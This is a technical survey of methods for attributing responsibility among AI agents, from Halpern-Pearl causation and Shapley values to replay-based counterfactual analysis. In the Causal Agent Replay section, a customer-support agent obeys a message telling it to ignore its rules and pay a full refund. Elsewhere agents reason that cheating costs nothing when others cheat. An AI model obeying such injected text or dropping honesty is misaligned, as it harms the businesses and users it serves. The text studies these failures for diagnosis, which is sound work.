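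Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed an influential alternative. They describe a case with variables and equations, like the formula above, and let the but-for test take place in circumstances that differ from the real ones. An event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Some setting of the other variables makes the outcome depend on the event. This setting must not create the connection artificially. As long as the event happens, the outcome must still follow, even if only part of the setting applies and other variables keep their real values.
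3. The event includes nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing could count as the cause of a fire.

If B had not supplied the figure, the error would have appeared if A supplied it and not otherwise. A is therefore an actual cause, and so is B by the same argument. C already passed the ordinary but-for test, so all three agents are causes.

Wright's NESS test, used in law, is similar to this definition, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the two. Under the NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. A's figure qualifies because it and C's failure were sufficient together, and C's failure would not have been sufficient without it.

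Because the 2005 definition allows imaginary circumstances, it has some odd results. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, only the winner's 17 voters are causes of the victory. But if the ballot also lists a third candidate, who gets no votes, the two losing voters become causes too. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, avoids this with a stricter version that lets the investigator hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Under this version, C is still a cause, but A alone is not, because B actually supplied the figure. A's and B's actions are jointly a cause, and Halpern calls each one "part of a cause".

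The stricter version distinguishes this case from one in which the error needed both researchers, where each would be a cause by itself. It is also easier to compute, though deciding whether a single event is a cause is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network.

### When one cause gets there first

Philosophers call cases like this one, where two sufficient causes both operate, *overdetermination*. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats overdetermination and *preemption*, where one sufficient cause stops the other from operating, as two standard test cases.

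Suppose C uses the figure in the first message it receives and never opens the second. If A's message arrives first, the published figure comes from A, but A fails the but-for test because C would have used B's figure if A had sent nothing.

The original formula treats A and B identically here. Halpern and Pearl distinguish them by adding variables for the route the error took, in this case whether C used A's figure and whether C used B's. The investigator can then hold fixed the fact that C did not use B's figure and remove A's message. The error disappears, so A is a cause. Removing B's message changes nothing, whichever facts the investigator holds fixed, so B is not a cause.

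Halpern and Pearl compare this to a murder trial in which two people fired. To show whose bullet killed the victim, the prosecution needs a fact that would have been different if the other bullet had been fatal, such as the side where the fatal bullet entered. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a log entry showing which message C opened. A log showing only that A and B both sent messages would not be enough.

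### Failures to act

C's contribution was an omission, and omissions are hard to attribute only to the agent that seems responsible. Halpern and Pearl discuss a doctor who forgets to treat a patient, which is a cause of the patient's continued illness, as most people would expect. But if the hospital has 99 other doctors who could have given the treatment, their failures to do so are also causes in a model that includes their actions. By the same reasoning, every agent with permission to open the draft would be a cause of the published error.

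Halpern and Pearl leave this to whoever builds the model, who can omit the other doctors. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) instead adds information about what normally happens. In a later version of this approach, an alternative counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. It is normal for an editor to check a figure but not for an unrelated agent to open the draft and check it, so the unrelated agent's failure to check it is not a cause.

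This rule gives sensible answers, but what counts as normal depends partly on what each agent was supposed to do. An investigator who uses it therefore cannot establish causes before considering duties.

### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, so A, B and C count equally as causes. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) introduced a score to distinguish such causes. An event's degree of responsibility is zero if it isn't an actual cause and 1/(k + 1) if it is, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event.

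- For C, no other change is needed, so k = 0 and the degree is 1.
- For A, one other change is needed, namely that B doesn't supply the figure. So k = 1 and the degree is 1/2.
- For B, the same reasoning gives 1/2.

The scores (1/2, 1/2, 1) add up to 2. They need not add up to 1, because each score separately measures how close one agent was to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an 11-voter election. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6 and the total is 11/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1 and the total is 6. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

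The score is useful for finding weak points. If ten researchers had supplied the same false figure, each would have a degree of 1/10, but C's would still be 1. Improving any one researcher would not have prevented the error, but adding a second editor might have. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, adds that the score broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

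The degree of responsibility is less useful for dividing an outcome among agents. A voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although the second shared the decision with 99 others. Chockler and Halpern suggested that the Shapley value might distinguish these cases, and it does. If a coalition consists of the winning voters who keep their votes, all 100 are needed to win, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/100.

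### The Shapley value

Shapley (1953) proposed a way to share the benefits of cooperation among the members of a group, and the same calculation can share out a loss. For each group of agents S, let v(S) be 1 if the error would still have occurred had the agents in S acted as they did and the others acted correctly, and 0 otherwise. In the example, v is 1 for {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for every other group.

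Now add the failures one at a time, in every possible order, and note which one completes the error.

| Order | Agent whose failure completes the error |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C completes the error in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each, so the shares are (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). For n agents, the general formula is

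φᵢ = the sum, over all groups S without agent i, of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in S come before agent i in a random order.

The case for this formula is that it follows from a few general requirements, or axioms. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use three:

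- *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the total.
- *Symmetry* requires that renaming the agents doesn't change anyone's share.
- *Strong monotonicity* requires that if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first is at least as large.

Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three.

The three rules give different numbers because they answer different questions.

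| Rule | A | B | C | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 1 | Could this agent alone have prevented the error? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | How close was this agent to being decisive? |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | What is this agent's share of a fixed total? |

The Shapley value has two weaknesses that matter for AI agents. The first is that it depends only on v, which describes what would have happened without various failures, not how the error came about. In the preemption case v is the same, so B still gets 1/6 even though C never opened B's message. An investigator could avoid this by holding fixed that C did not use B's figure and then calculating the shares, which gives (1/2, 0, 1/2).

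The other weakness is that the shares depend on how many agents there are, and AI agents are easy to copy. With m researchers supplying the same false figure, C's share is m/(m + 1) and each researcher's is 1/(m(m + 1)). Suppose the company that runs A replaces it with nine identical copies, which all make the same mistake, bringing the number of researchers to ten. The company's share falls from 17% to 8%, B's falls from 17% to under 1%, and C's rises from 67% to 91%. Treating all the copies as one agent restores the original shares, so someone has to decide what counts as one agent.

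### What acting otherwise means

All these rules compare what an agent did with what it could have done instead. So far, the alternative for a researcher has been to supply no figure, but it could also be to supply the correct one. Suppose that if A had supplied the correct figure, C would have noticed that A and B disagreed and looked up the answer. The error then depended on both researchers as well as C, and every score changes.

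| Rule | If A or B would otherwise have supplied nothing | If A or B would otherwise have supplied the correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Degree of responsibility | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Shapley value | (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

The events are the same in both columns. Halpern and Pearl's article contains a similar case, in which two arsonists drop matches and either match is enough to burn down the forest. Neither arsonist is a but-for cause if the alternative to dropping a match is doing nothing. In a variant, either arsonist alone could have saved the forest by calling the fire department.

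An agent's score can depend on what another agent could have done. Halpern describes two companies that pollute a river, one with 100 kilograms and the other with 60, when 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the 2005 definition, the smaller polluter is a cause if the larger one could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, because the fish would then have died only if the smaller one dumped its 60. If the larger polluter could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, the smaller one is not a cause.

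The shares also depend on how well the alternative would have worked. If C's check would have caught the false figure only 80% of the time, v becomes the probability of an error. C's Shapley share then falls to about 0.53, and each researcher's rises to about 0.23.

### Blame and what an agent could foresee

The scores so far don't depend on what the agents knew. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *degree of blame* as the average of its degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and nobody knows which one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thought every rifle was equally likely to hold the live bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

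Suppose A knew that its figure was out of date. It expected C to check with probability 90%, and thought there was a 20% chance that B would use the same figure. A's degree of blame is then

0.1 × (0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.09

If C thought there was a 10% chance that the draft contained a false figure, its degree of blame is 0.10. A and C are then almost equally to blame, although C has twice A's degree of responsibility and four times A's Shapley share.

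Judging blame by an agent's actual beliefs can be too lenient. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-known side effects would have no blame, so Chockler and Halpern allow an investigator to use the beliefs the doctor *should* have had. An auditor of AI agents could do the same, for example by assuming that an agent believed whatever a careful reader of its messages would have believed.

Friedenberg and Halpern start from a slightly different measure, which also considers the burden of acting differently. An agent's blameworthiness depends on how much less likely it believed another action would have made the outcome, and is lower if that action would have been burdensome. An editor that skipped a quick lookup is more blameworthy than one that would have needed a week to check.

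This measure fails for groups when it is applied to one agent at a time. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more of the fishermen overfish. Each is nearly certain that at least ten others will overfish, so each correctly believes that holding back would not save the fish. All of them overfish and the fish die out, yet each has a blameworthiness near zero.

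One method assesses the group first. A group is blameworthy if its members could have coordinated, with reasonable effort, to make the outcome less likely. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. For example, if fishermen who overfished had no common language, coordination would have been very difficult and nobody is very blameworthy. If they could easily have agreed on fines, the group is highly blameworthy and its members share the blame.

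In a worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but five members vote no. Members can put social pressure on one another, at a cost, to raise everyone's chance of voting yes. The results depend on what a member who voted no believed beforehand.

| What the member believed | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and changing her own vote would cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
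| The same, but changing her own vote would cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| As in the first row, but social pressure was less effective | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| As in the first row, but others had only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |

When pressure is less effective, the group's blame falls but the member's share rises slightly, because her own vote then matters more. The shares add up to the group's blame, which may be less than one, so some of the outcome may be nobody's fault.

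Networks of AI agents could easily end up in the fishermen's position, since an agent that sees many others cheating may reasonably conclude that its own honesty won't change the result. Most agents can't arrange fines or rewrite their network's rules, but the people who designed the network usually can, which suggests including them in the group.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An action often affects an outcome through other agents' responses to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) measures how much of an action's effect passes through a chosen set of agents. It starts with the *total counterfactual effect*, which is how much the outcome of a particular run would have changed, on average, if an agent had acted differently at one point.

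Suppose C would have checked A's figure if A had noted that it might be out of date. The agent-specific effect compares three versions of events.

| Version | A's message | C's response | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | No note | Doesn't check | Wrong |
| A's action changes | Note | Checks | Right |
| Only C's response changes | No note | Checks | Right |

The third version keeps A's original message but has C respond as it would have to the note. The C-specific effect is the difference between the outcome of this version and the actual outcome. Here it equals the note's whole effect, so the note would have helped only by making C check. In general, the third version has the chosen agents act as they would have after the change, while all other agents repeat their actual actions.

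Even experimental data can't generally identify these effects, because two models can predict the same observations in every experiment but differ on what would have happened in one particular run. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The first is that the random influences on different actions and events are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. The second, *noise monotonicity*, treats each random influence as a number and requires that, in any given circumstances, a higher number never moves the result backwards along a fixed ordering.

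In the trial of careful and careless workers, carelessness could have caused anywhere from a third to all of the careless worker's failures. If we assume noise monotonicity, with failure ranked below success, every run that would fail with the careful worker would also fail with the careless one, and the share caused by carelessness is exactly a third. Observed data cannot rule out this assumption, because a noise-monotonic model can reproduce any pattern of observed behaviour in the kind of system under study.

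They tested the method on a simulated patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At each step, an AI recommends a treatment, and a simulated clinician accepts it or substitutes another. From treatments that failed, the researchers selected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, close to 40% of the AI's selected actions had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician, so much of the benefit of a different recommendation came from how the clinician would have reacted. The effect through the clinician fell to zero, as it should, when the clinician always accepted the AI's advice.

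The sepsis results changed little when the researchers tried five other orderings for noise monotonicity. In a second simulation, where they knew the true model, some wrong orderings caused large errors. An auditor would rarely know the true model, and so couldn't tell whether the chosen ordering had caused a large error.

### Splitting an effect between agents and their environment

In a follow-up, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the total counterfactual effect completely. They insert an intermediate version of events, in which all the agents later act as they would have after the change, but the environment receives the original action. Then

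total effect = (intermediate − actual) + (changed − intermediate)

where each word stands for the average outcome in that version. The first bracket is the part that passes through agents, and the second is the part that passes through the environment.

In one simulated case, a patient died after the clinician accepted the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation. Overriding that advice and giving drugs that raise blood pressure would have had an 82% chance of success. Of those 82 percentage points, about 37 would have come from how the AI and the clinician acted afterwards and 45 from the patient's condition.

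The method then divides the agents' part with the Shapley value. It divides the environment's part among the patient's later states, according to how much uncertainty about that part would fall if the random influences at each point were known. Nearly all of the environment's part went to the patient's state three steps after the decision.

The researchers suggest using these figures to assign blame more precisely. A clinician who was new to the AI might have foreseen the drugs' effect on the patient, but not how the AI would change its later advice. The AI's responses account for 26.5% of the total effect, so the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it.

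Across 8,728 alternative actions, the sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their combined effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares add up to the combined effect by construction, so the fact that they did is not evidence that the individual shares are right.

In another of their experiments, a language model acted as planner and told two other agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one of those agents pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending that agent to a different destination. The planner still got a share of zero, because it couldn't act on the environment directly, and the agent that carried the object got the whole part of the effect attributed to agents. Under this rule, an agent that only sends messages gets no share of an effect that passes through its messages,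 so the rule is unsuitable for finding who misled whom.

### Why average effects don't determine shares

An experiment on spillovers can measure how much one agent's behaviour affects others on average, but two teams with the same average effect can need different divisions of the outcome among their agents. Suppose one team's editor prints a false figure if either of two researchers supplies it, while another team's editor prints it only if both do. Neither editor checks the official statistics. An experimenter independently makes each researcher supply the false figure with probability 1/2.

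| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error if A supplies the false figure | 1 | 1/2 |
| Chance of an error if A doesn't | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average effect of A's false figure | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley shares when both researchers supply it | (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

The average effect is the same in both teams, but A is a but-for cause of the error only in the second. The experimenter could tell the teams apart by recording the results for each combination of treatments instead of averaging them.

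When outcomes are partly random, even those detailed results may not be enough, as with the careless worker. Chockler and Halpern give an example with the same percentages, in which a farmer's insecticide raises the neighbours' chance of catching a cold, and each cold costs $300. If a particular neighbour catches a cold, Chockler and Halpern put the farmer's degree of blame at one third, or $100, by assuming that spraying never protects anyone from a cold. Without that assumption, the farmer could owe up to $300.

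### Is any division correct?

There may be no correct share for each agent. The error in the report needed both a false figure and a failure to check, and no further fact about the case determines how much of it was due to each. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, not from a fixed amount in each. On this view, the efficiency axiom is mistaken because it assumes that the whole can be divided.

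Young's theorem doesn't answer this objection, since it shows only that the Shapley value is the one rule that meets certain requirements, and somebody could reasonably prefer different requirements. For example, a company might divide the loss equally between the research stage and the editing stage, because both had to fail, and then divide the researchers' half equally between A and B. That gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), which adds up to one and treats A and B alike. The rule breaks the symmetry axiom in general because it treats stages, not agents, as the equal units. The split between agents and environment is also a choice. Triantafyllou and colleagues' intermediate version changes the agents' responses first, and changing the environment's response first can give different proportions.

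The people who developed these definitions mostly accept the point. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the "right" one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. Usefulness depends on the purpose. A developer looking for a single repair needs the but-for test, and one deciding where to add a backup needs the degree of responsibility. Companies that have agreed to split a loss need shares that add up to the whole loss, which the Shapley value gives them. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to legal cases in which successive parties each added to the damage, and found that the results fitted some earlier judgments well. Courts don't always divide damages, however, because under joint and several liability an injured party can recover the full amount from any one defendant.

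The best reply to the objection is therefore to choose a rule for its purpose and declare it before anything goes wrong. This prevents anyone from choosing the rule to suit the result, although it doesn't turn a share into a measurement. The declaration should include the name of the rule, what counts as one agent, what each agent should have done instead, which facts an investigator may hold fixed, and whose beliefs count if foresight matters. Suppose different companies run A, B and C, and the false figure costs a customer $12,000. C's company would pay $8,000 under the Shapley value but $6,000 under the division by stages. If nobody chose the rule beforehand, the companies will argue over that $2,000 even when they agree on every fact about what their agents did.

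## Replaying an incident with one agent changed

Each rule for dividing responsibility for the wrong export figure among A, B and C depends on what would have happened if some of them had acted differently. In that example, this could be calculated from a formula. After a real incident, investigators can often find out by replaying it. They restore the agents to a recorded moment, change one thing and rerun everything that followed.

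### How a replay works

Suppose investigators restore the report team to the moment before A sends its message. They delete the false figure from the message, then let the later agents continue until the report is finished. Each such continuation is called a rollout. Because language models are partly random, the investigators run 100 rollouts with the changed message and 100 with the original. The report contains the error in 60 of the changed rollouts and 90 of the unchanged ones. From that moment on, the false figure in A's message raised the chance of an error by 30 percentage points.

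This is still an average, but only over the ways that one run could have continued. As with the careless worker, it only puts bounds on what happened in the actual run. The message caused between 30 and 40 of every 90 errors, so the chance that it caused the published error is between 33% and 44%.

A replay that changes one piece of information must change every copy of it. If A also saved the false figure in a shared file, C can still read it there after it is deleted from the message. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes the effect of what an agent reads from the total effect of an earlier error, which may also have altered files or databases. To measure the total effect, investigators must restart from before the error or edit both the history and the files.

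### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes an open-source tool that replays an agent's run step by step. It offers five interventions at a chosen step:

- redraw the agent's action from the same model, with nothing else changed
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the history that the agent read
- switch to a different model from that step on.

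Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, chooses to grant the request, pays the refund and sends the customer a polite reply. The tool redraws each step in turn to find which one changed the outcome.

Resampling an early step is a problem because it also resamples every later one. Suppose the agent decides to refund 30% of the time and always carries out its decision.

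| Step redrawn | Refund issued | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| Deciding | 30% | −70 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order had nothing to do with the refund, but it appears to matter because redrawing it makes the agent decide again. Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero, which here is the decision. Shah calls this step the point of commitment because redrawing later steps no longer prevents the failure.

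The rule has drawbacks for a team of agents. It selects the last chance to avoid the failure, which often belongs to a reviewer. If C would check the export figure half the time, the rule selects C, no matter which agent introduced the mistake. Redrawing also can't reveal a mistake that an agent would make every time. If the planner in the invoice example always specifies the wrong time zone, every redraw produces the same wrong bills, so the planner's effect is zero. To detect the mistake, the investigator would have to force the correct time zone.

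Single-step effects also double-count when two steps cause a failure together, so Shah estimates Shapley values as well. A group's value is the chance of failure when its steps stay as recorded and the model redraws the rest. Shah tested this on an artificial process that fails only if two steps both go wrong. If q is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, the exact total to divide between the steps is 1 − q². Its value is 0.91, which implies that q = 0.3. Keeping one bad step raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.30, and keeping the other as well raises it to 1. Each step's exact share is the average of these two increases, (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for an irrelevant third step, and its shares added up to 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, far more than the total.

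Shah's two validation tests use artificial processes with known answers, so they show that the calculations work, but not that the tool finds the right step in a real incident. The support-agent demonstration uses imitation tools, and Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

### What changes when nobody changes anything

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a run departs from its record after a change of model. It used about 900 rollouts of coding agents working on real software bugs, with two models from the Qwen3 family. Gonuguntla stopped each run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt its software environment, and gave the recorded history to either the same model or the other one. The rebuilding worked almost perfectly, with only one of 11,702 repeated commands returning a different code.

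The table shows what happened after the earlier stopping point. A recorded state counts as valid until the first action that differs from the record.

| Model after the restart | First action differs | Later recorded states still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Small replaced by large | 74% | 3% |
| Small, unchanged | 35% | 27% |
| Large replaced by small | 77% | 8% |
| Large, unchanged | 6% | 74% |

These results undermine log-stitching, in which an evaluator predicts the effect of a switch from recorded runs alone. After an early switch, 92–97% of the recorded states no longer apply. Gonuguntla also tested such predictions directly, by forecasting that each switched run would have the same result as the new model's logged run on that bug. The forecasts missed all three successes that followed a switch and included two that didn't happen. Predicting failure every time would have been right in two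 of those five cases.

Live replay avoids that problem because it generates the later states anew, but it needs an unchanged control every time. The small model's replacement chose a different first action in 74% of cases, but the small model itself did so in 35% when replayed unchanged. Without the control, someone might attribute all the differences in the 74% to the switch.

The study provides less evidence about outcomes. It covered only single agents and small models, which fixed at most 3% of the bugs in their original runs. Only five outcomes changed, on three bugs, all after a switch. None of the 359 controls ended differently, but a control was unlikely to do so when nearly every run failed.

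Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, found that replaying a run can often change its outcome even when no action is changed. They collected 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office, choosing failures that tended to recur. They then restarted each run at a random step and had the agent repeat its recorded action. Even so, 27.7% of these continuations succeeded. They therefore score a proposed correction by taking the success rate after the corrected action and subtracting the success rate after the original action at the same step.

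In one run, an agent failed to send a customer a complete email. A proposed correction at step 42 led to success in none of five continuations, while repeating the original action, as a control, led to success in three. This suggests that the correction made success less likely, though five continuations are too few to be sure. An investigator who tested only the correction would have seen just that it didn't help.

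Other corrections to the same run worked. When the agent sent a better email at step 43, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five when it sent its original email. When it looked up an order at step 34, three succeeded, compared with none when it repeated its original action. A replay can therefore show that a change would probably have prevented a failure, but it may not identify a single step to blame.

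In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with teams in which an orchestrator directs other agents. They edited the orchestrator's plan or instructions at a suspected failure and re-ran the team. This turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. Several edits could repair the same failure. A successful edit to the orchestrator's instructions doesn't prove that the orchestrator was at fault. In one case, the orchestrator told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. A better instruction might have avoided the failure, but both agents made a mistake.

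### Why identical replays differ

Part of the variation comes from the servers that run the models. A server handles many requests together, and the way it groups them slightly changes the rounding in a model's arithmetic. When two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how consistent replays are on school mathematics problems. At points where a model had nearly chosen a different token (a word or part of a word), Matteson substituted that token, continued both versions several times and compared their success rates. In 9–23% of cases, two identical batches with the same random seeds disagreed on whether the substitution raised, lowered or did not change the success rate. Both batches resumed from the model's saved internal state. Most replays feed the transcript back in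 as fresh text. In Matteson's tests, doing this raised the disagreement by another 14–28 percentage points.

All the disagreement disappeared with software that makes the arithmetic independent of how requests are grouped. Without it, errors were about equally likely in either direction, so averages over many tokens remained nearly correct, but choosing the most important tokens was much less reliable. An investigator who looks for the step with the largest effect faces the same problem.

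A saved state can also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states in a test environment where tools failed at random, using a fixed sequence of decisions in place of a model. The restored copies matched the saved files exactly, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20%. The saved files had omitted the position of the random-number generator that decided when tools failed. Saving that position too removed every difference.

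Comparing the five restored copies with one another would have missed this fault, because they all restarted the generator from the same wrong place and so always agreed. Checking the final result would also have missed it, because the test program retried each tool until it worked, so the result never changed. Only a comparison with the original run exposed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that anyone who explains a failure by replay should report how often an unedited replay matches the original. An exact match may be impossible for models on somebody else's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to one such model with the same input and seed, none gave the same answer. In such cases, investigators have to compare distributions of outcomes over many rollouts.

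### Blocking a link or removing a message

Investigators can also change the communication graph. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, block one link at a time, so that agent v no longer receives agent u's output, and run the whole team again on the same question. The link's effect is

effect of link = team's score with the link − team's score without it

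They run each version five times, so measuring a team of five agents with ten links takes 55 runs, five with the complete team and five with each link removed in turn. They also check whether the final answers become less consistent without the link. They use these measurements to train a second model that predicts which links a new team can do without. Removing those links from teams designed by four existing methods cut the text processed by 20–26% and slightly raised average accuracy.

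The method is meant to make teams cheaper and would need changes before it could explain failures. It sets negative effects to zero, so a link that spreads mistakes gets the same score as one that does nothing. It also runs the team from the beginning, so it measures a link's usual effect on that question, not its effect in a recorded run. Blocking one link at a time misses duplicated information. If A and B both send C the false export figure, blocking either link alone leaves the error in place, and both links score zero.

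Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, removed single messages instead. Five agents each proposed an answer to a problem, and a sixth read their saved messages and gave the final answer. In one engineering problem, all five proposed answers were wrong, but one message contained a formula that gives the correct answer, 7.00 mm. The sixth agent was right in 13 of 40 trials with all five messages, in none of 20 without the message containing the formula, and in 19 of 20 without a different wrong message. An investigator who only marked each message right or wrong would not have identified the useful one.

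As in Zhang and Emu's experiment, a gain might come simply from having more to read. To check, the researchers replaced messages with neutral text of the same word count. For one model, wrong messages that had helped in the first tests raised accuracy by 25.5 points compared with removing them and 20.0 points compared with neutral text, so most of the benefit came from their content.

Their results also show the danger of testing many messages and reporting the most striking effects. When they used new rollouts to re-test 73 wrong messages that had seemed helpful, they confirmed 34. On average, the effects were about a third as large as before. Anyone who replays every message in an incident should likewise use new rollouts to re-test the message that seems most responsible before attributing the outcome to it.

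### Comparing a message with its alternatives

Replaying an incident with a message removed compares that message with silence, but the agent would usually have sent a different message instead. Researchers who train teams of agents by reinforcement learning had to choose what to compare against long before language models. They were trying to work out what each agent had contributed to a reward shared by the whole team, a problem known as credit assignment.

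One early solution was the difference reward:

difference reward = team's reward − team's reward if this agent had taken a default action

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) points out that every agent then needs its own extra simulation, and that it is often unclear what the default action should be. The paper's method, COMA, avoids both problems by training a *critic*, a model that predicts the team's reward from everyone's actions. COMA compares the predicted reward for the agent's action with the average prediction over all the actions it might have taken, weighted by how likely each one was, while keeping the other agents' actions fixed.

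"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA on units in the video game StarCraft. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.6 if a unit attacks and 0.2 if it retreats, and the unit attacks 75% of the time and retreats otherwise. The weighted average is 0.5, so attacking gets a credit of 0.1 and retreating gets −0.3.

A language model can write too many different messages to list, so *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) samples a few. Its method, C3, keeps the history before a message fixed and samples several alternatives from the same agent. It then runs the rest of the team to the end several times after each message. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the others. Suppose A's recorded message leads to a correct report in one of four runs, and three alternatives do so in two, three and four of four. The recorded message's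 credit is then 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50. Unlike COMA, C3 lets later agents respond to the new message, and it measures the results instead of predicting them.

On a team of two agents solving mathematics problems, C3 ranked alternative messages much more accurately than a critic trained on the same rollouts. Its rankings correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 new rollouts per message, compared with 0.29 for the critic's. Two such references correlated with each other at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the best possible score.

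Ranking messages reliably was much harder in long chains of agents. The researchers split the rollouts for the first agent's messages into two halves and checked whether both ranked the messages alike. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It was so low in the ten-agent chain mainly because the first agent's choice of message made very little difference to the result. The reported variances imply that each message would need roughly 65 rollouts, instead of four, just to bring the random error down to the size of the true variation between messages.

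The choice between removing a message and replacing it with alternatives depends on the question, as did the choice of what A should have done instead. C3 compares an agent with its own usual behaviour, so, like Shah's redraws, it assigns no blame to an agent that always makes the same mistake. Removing the message would reveal that mistake. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) takes this approach, comparing the team's reward with and without one agent's contribution. But the later agents may then receive an input they would never normally see, such as an empty message, and their reaction to it becomes part of the measured effect.

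### The number of rollouts

Changing one agent at a time takes fairly few rollouts. With 100 rollouts per change and 100 for the unchanged control, a team of 5 needs 600 and a team of 20 needs 2,100. These tests miss cases like A and B, where either false figure alone was enough to produce the outcome. Changing every pair of agents as well would catch these cases but take 1,000 more rollouts for 5 agents and 19,000 more for 20.

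An exact Shapley value needs the chance of failure for every group of agents. With n agents there are 2ⁿ groups, which is 32 for 5 agents and 1,048,576 for 20. An investigator can instead estimate the value by sampling random orders and adding the agents one at a time. According to *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the computation then grows in proportion to the number of contributions instead of exponentially. Each order takes about n rollouts if the investigator runs each group once.

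| Method | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, 100 rollouts per group | 3,200 | about 105 million |
| 200 sampled orders | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 5,000 sampled orders | 25,000 | 100,000 |

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) suggests that a few hundred orders are enough to rank agents reliably, which seems optimistic for 20 agents with one rollout per group. If the outcomes before and after adding an agent differ half the time, 200 orders give each share a standard error of up to 0.05. The average share among 20 agents is at most 0.05, so 200 orders could pick out one dominant agent but not rank the others. With 5,000 orders, the standard error falls to 0.01. For 5 agents, the exact calculation is usually better, since its 3,200 rollouts give a standard error below 0.025.

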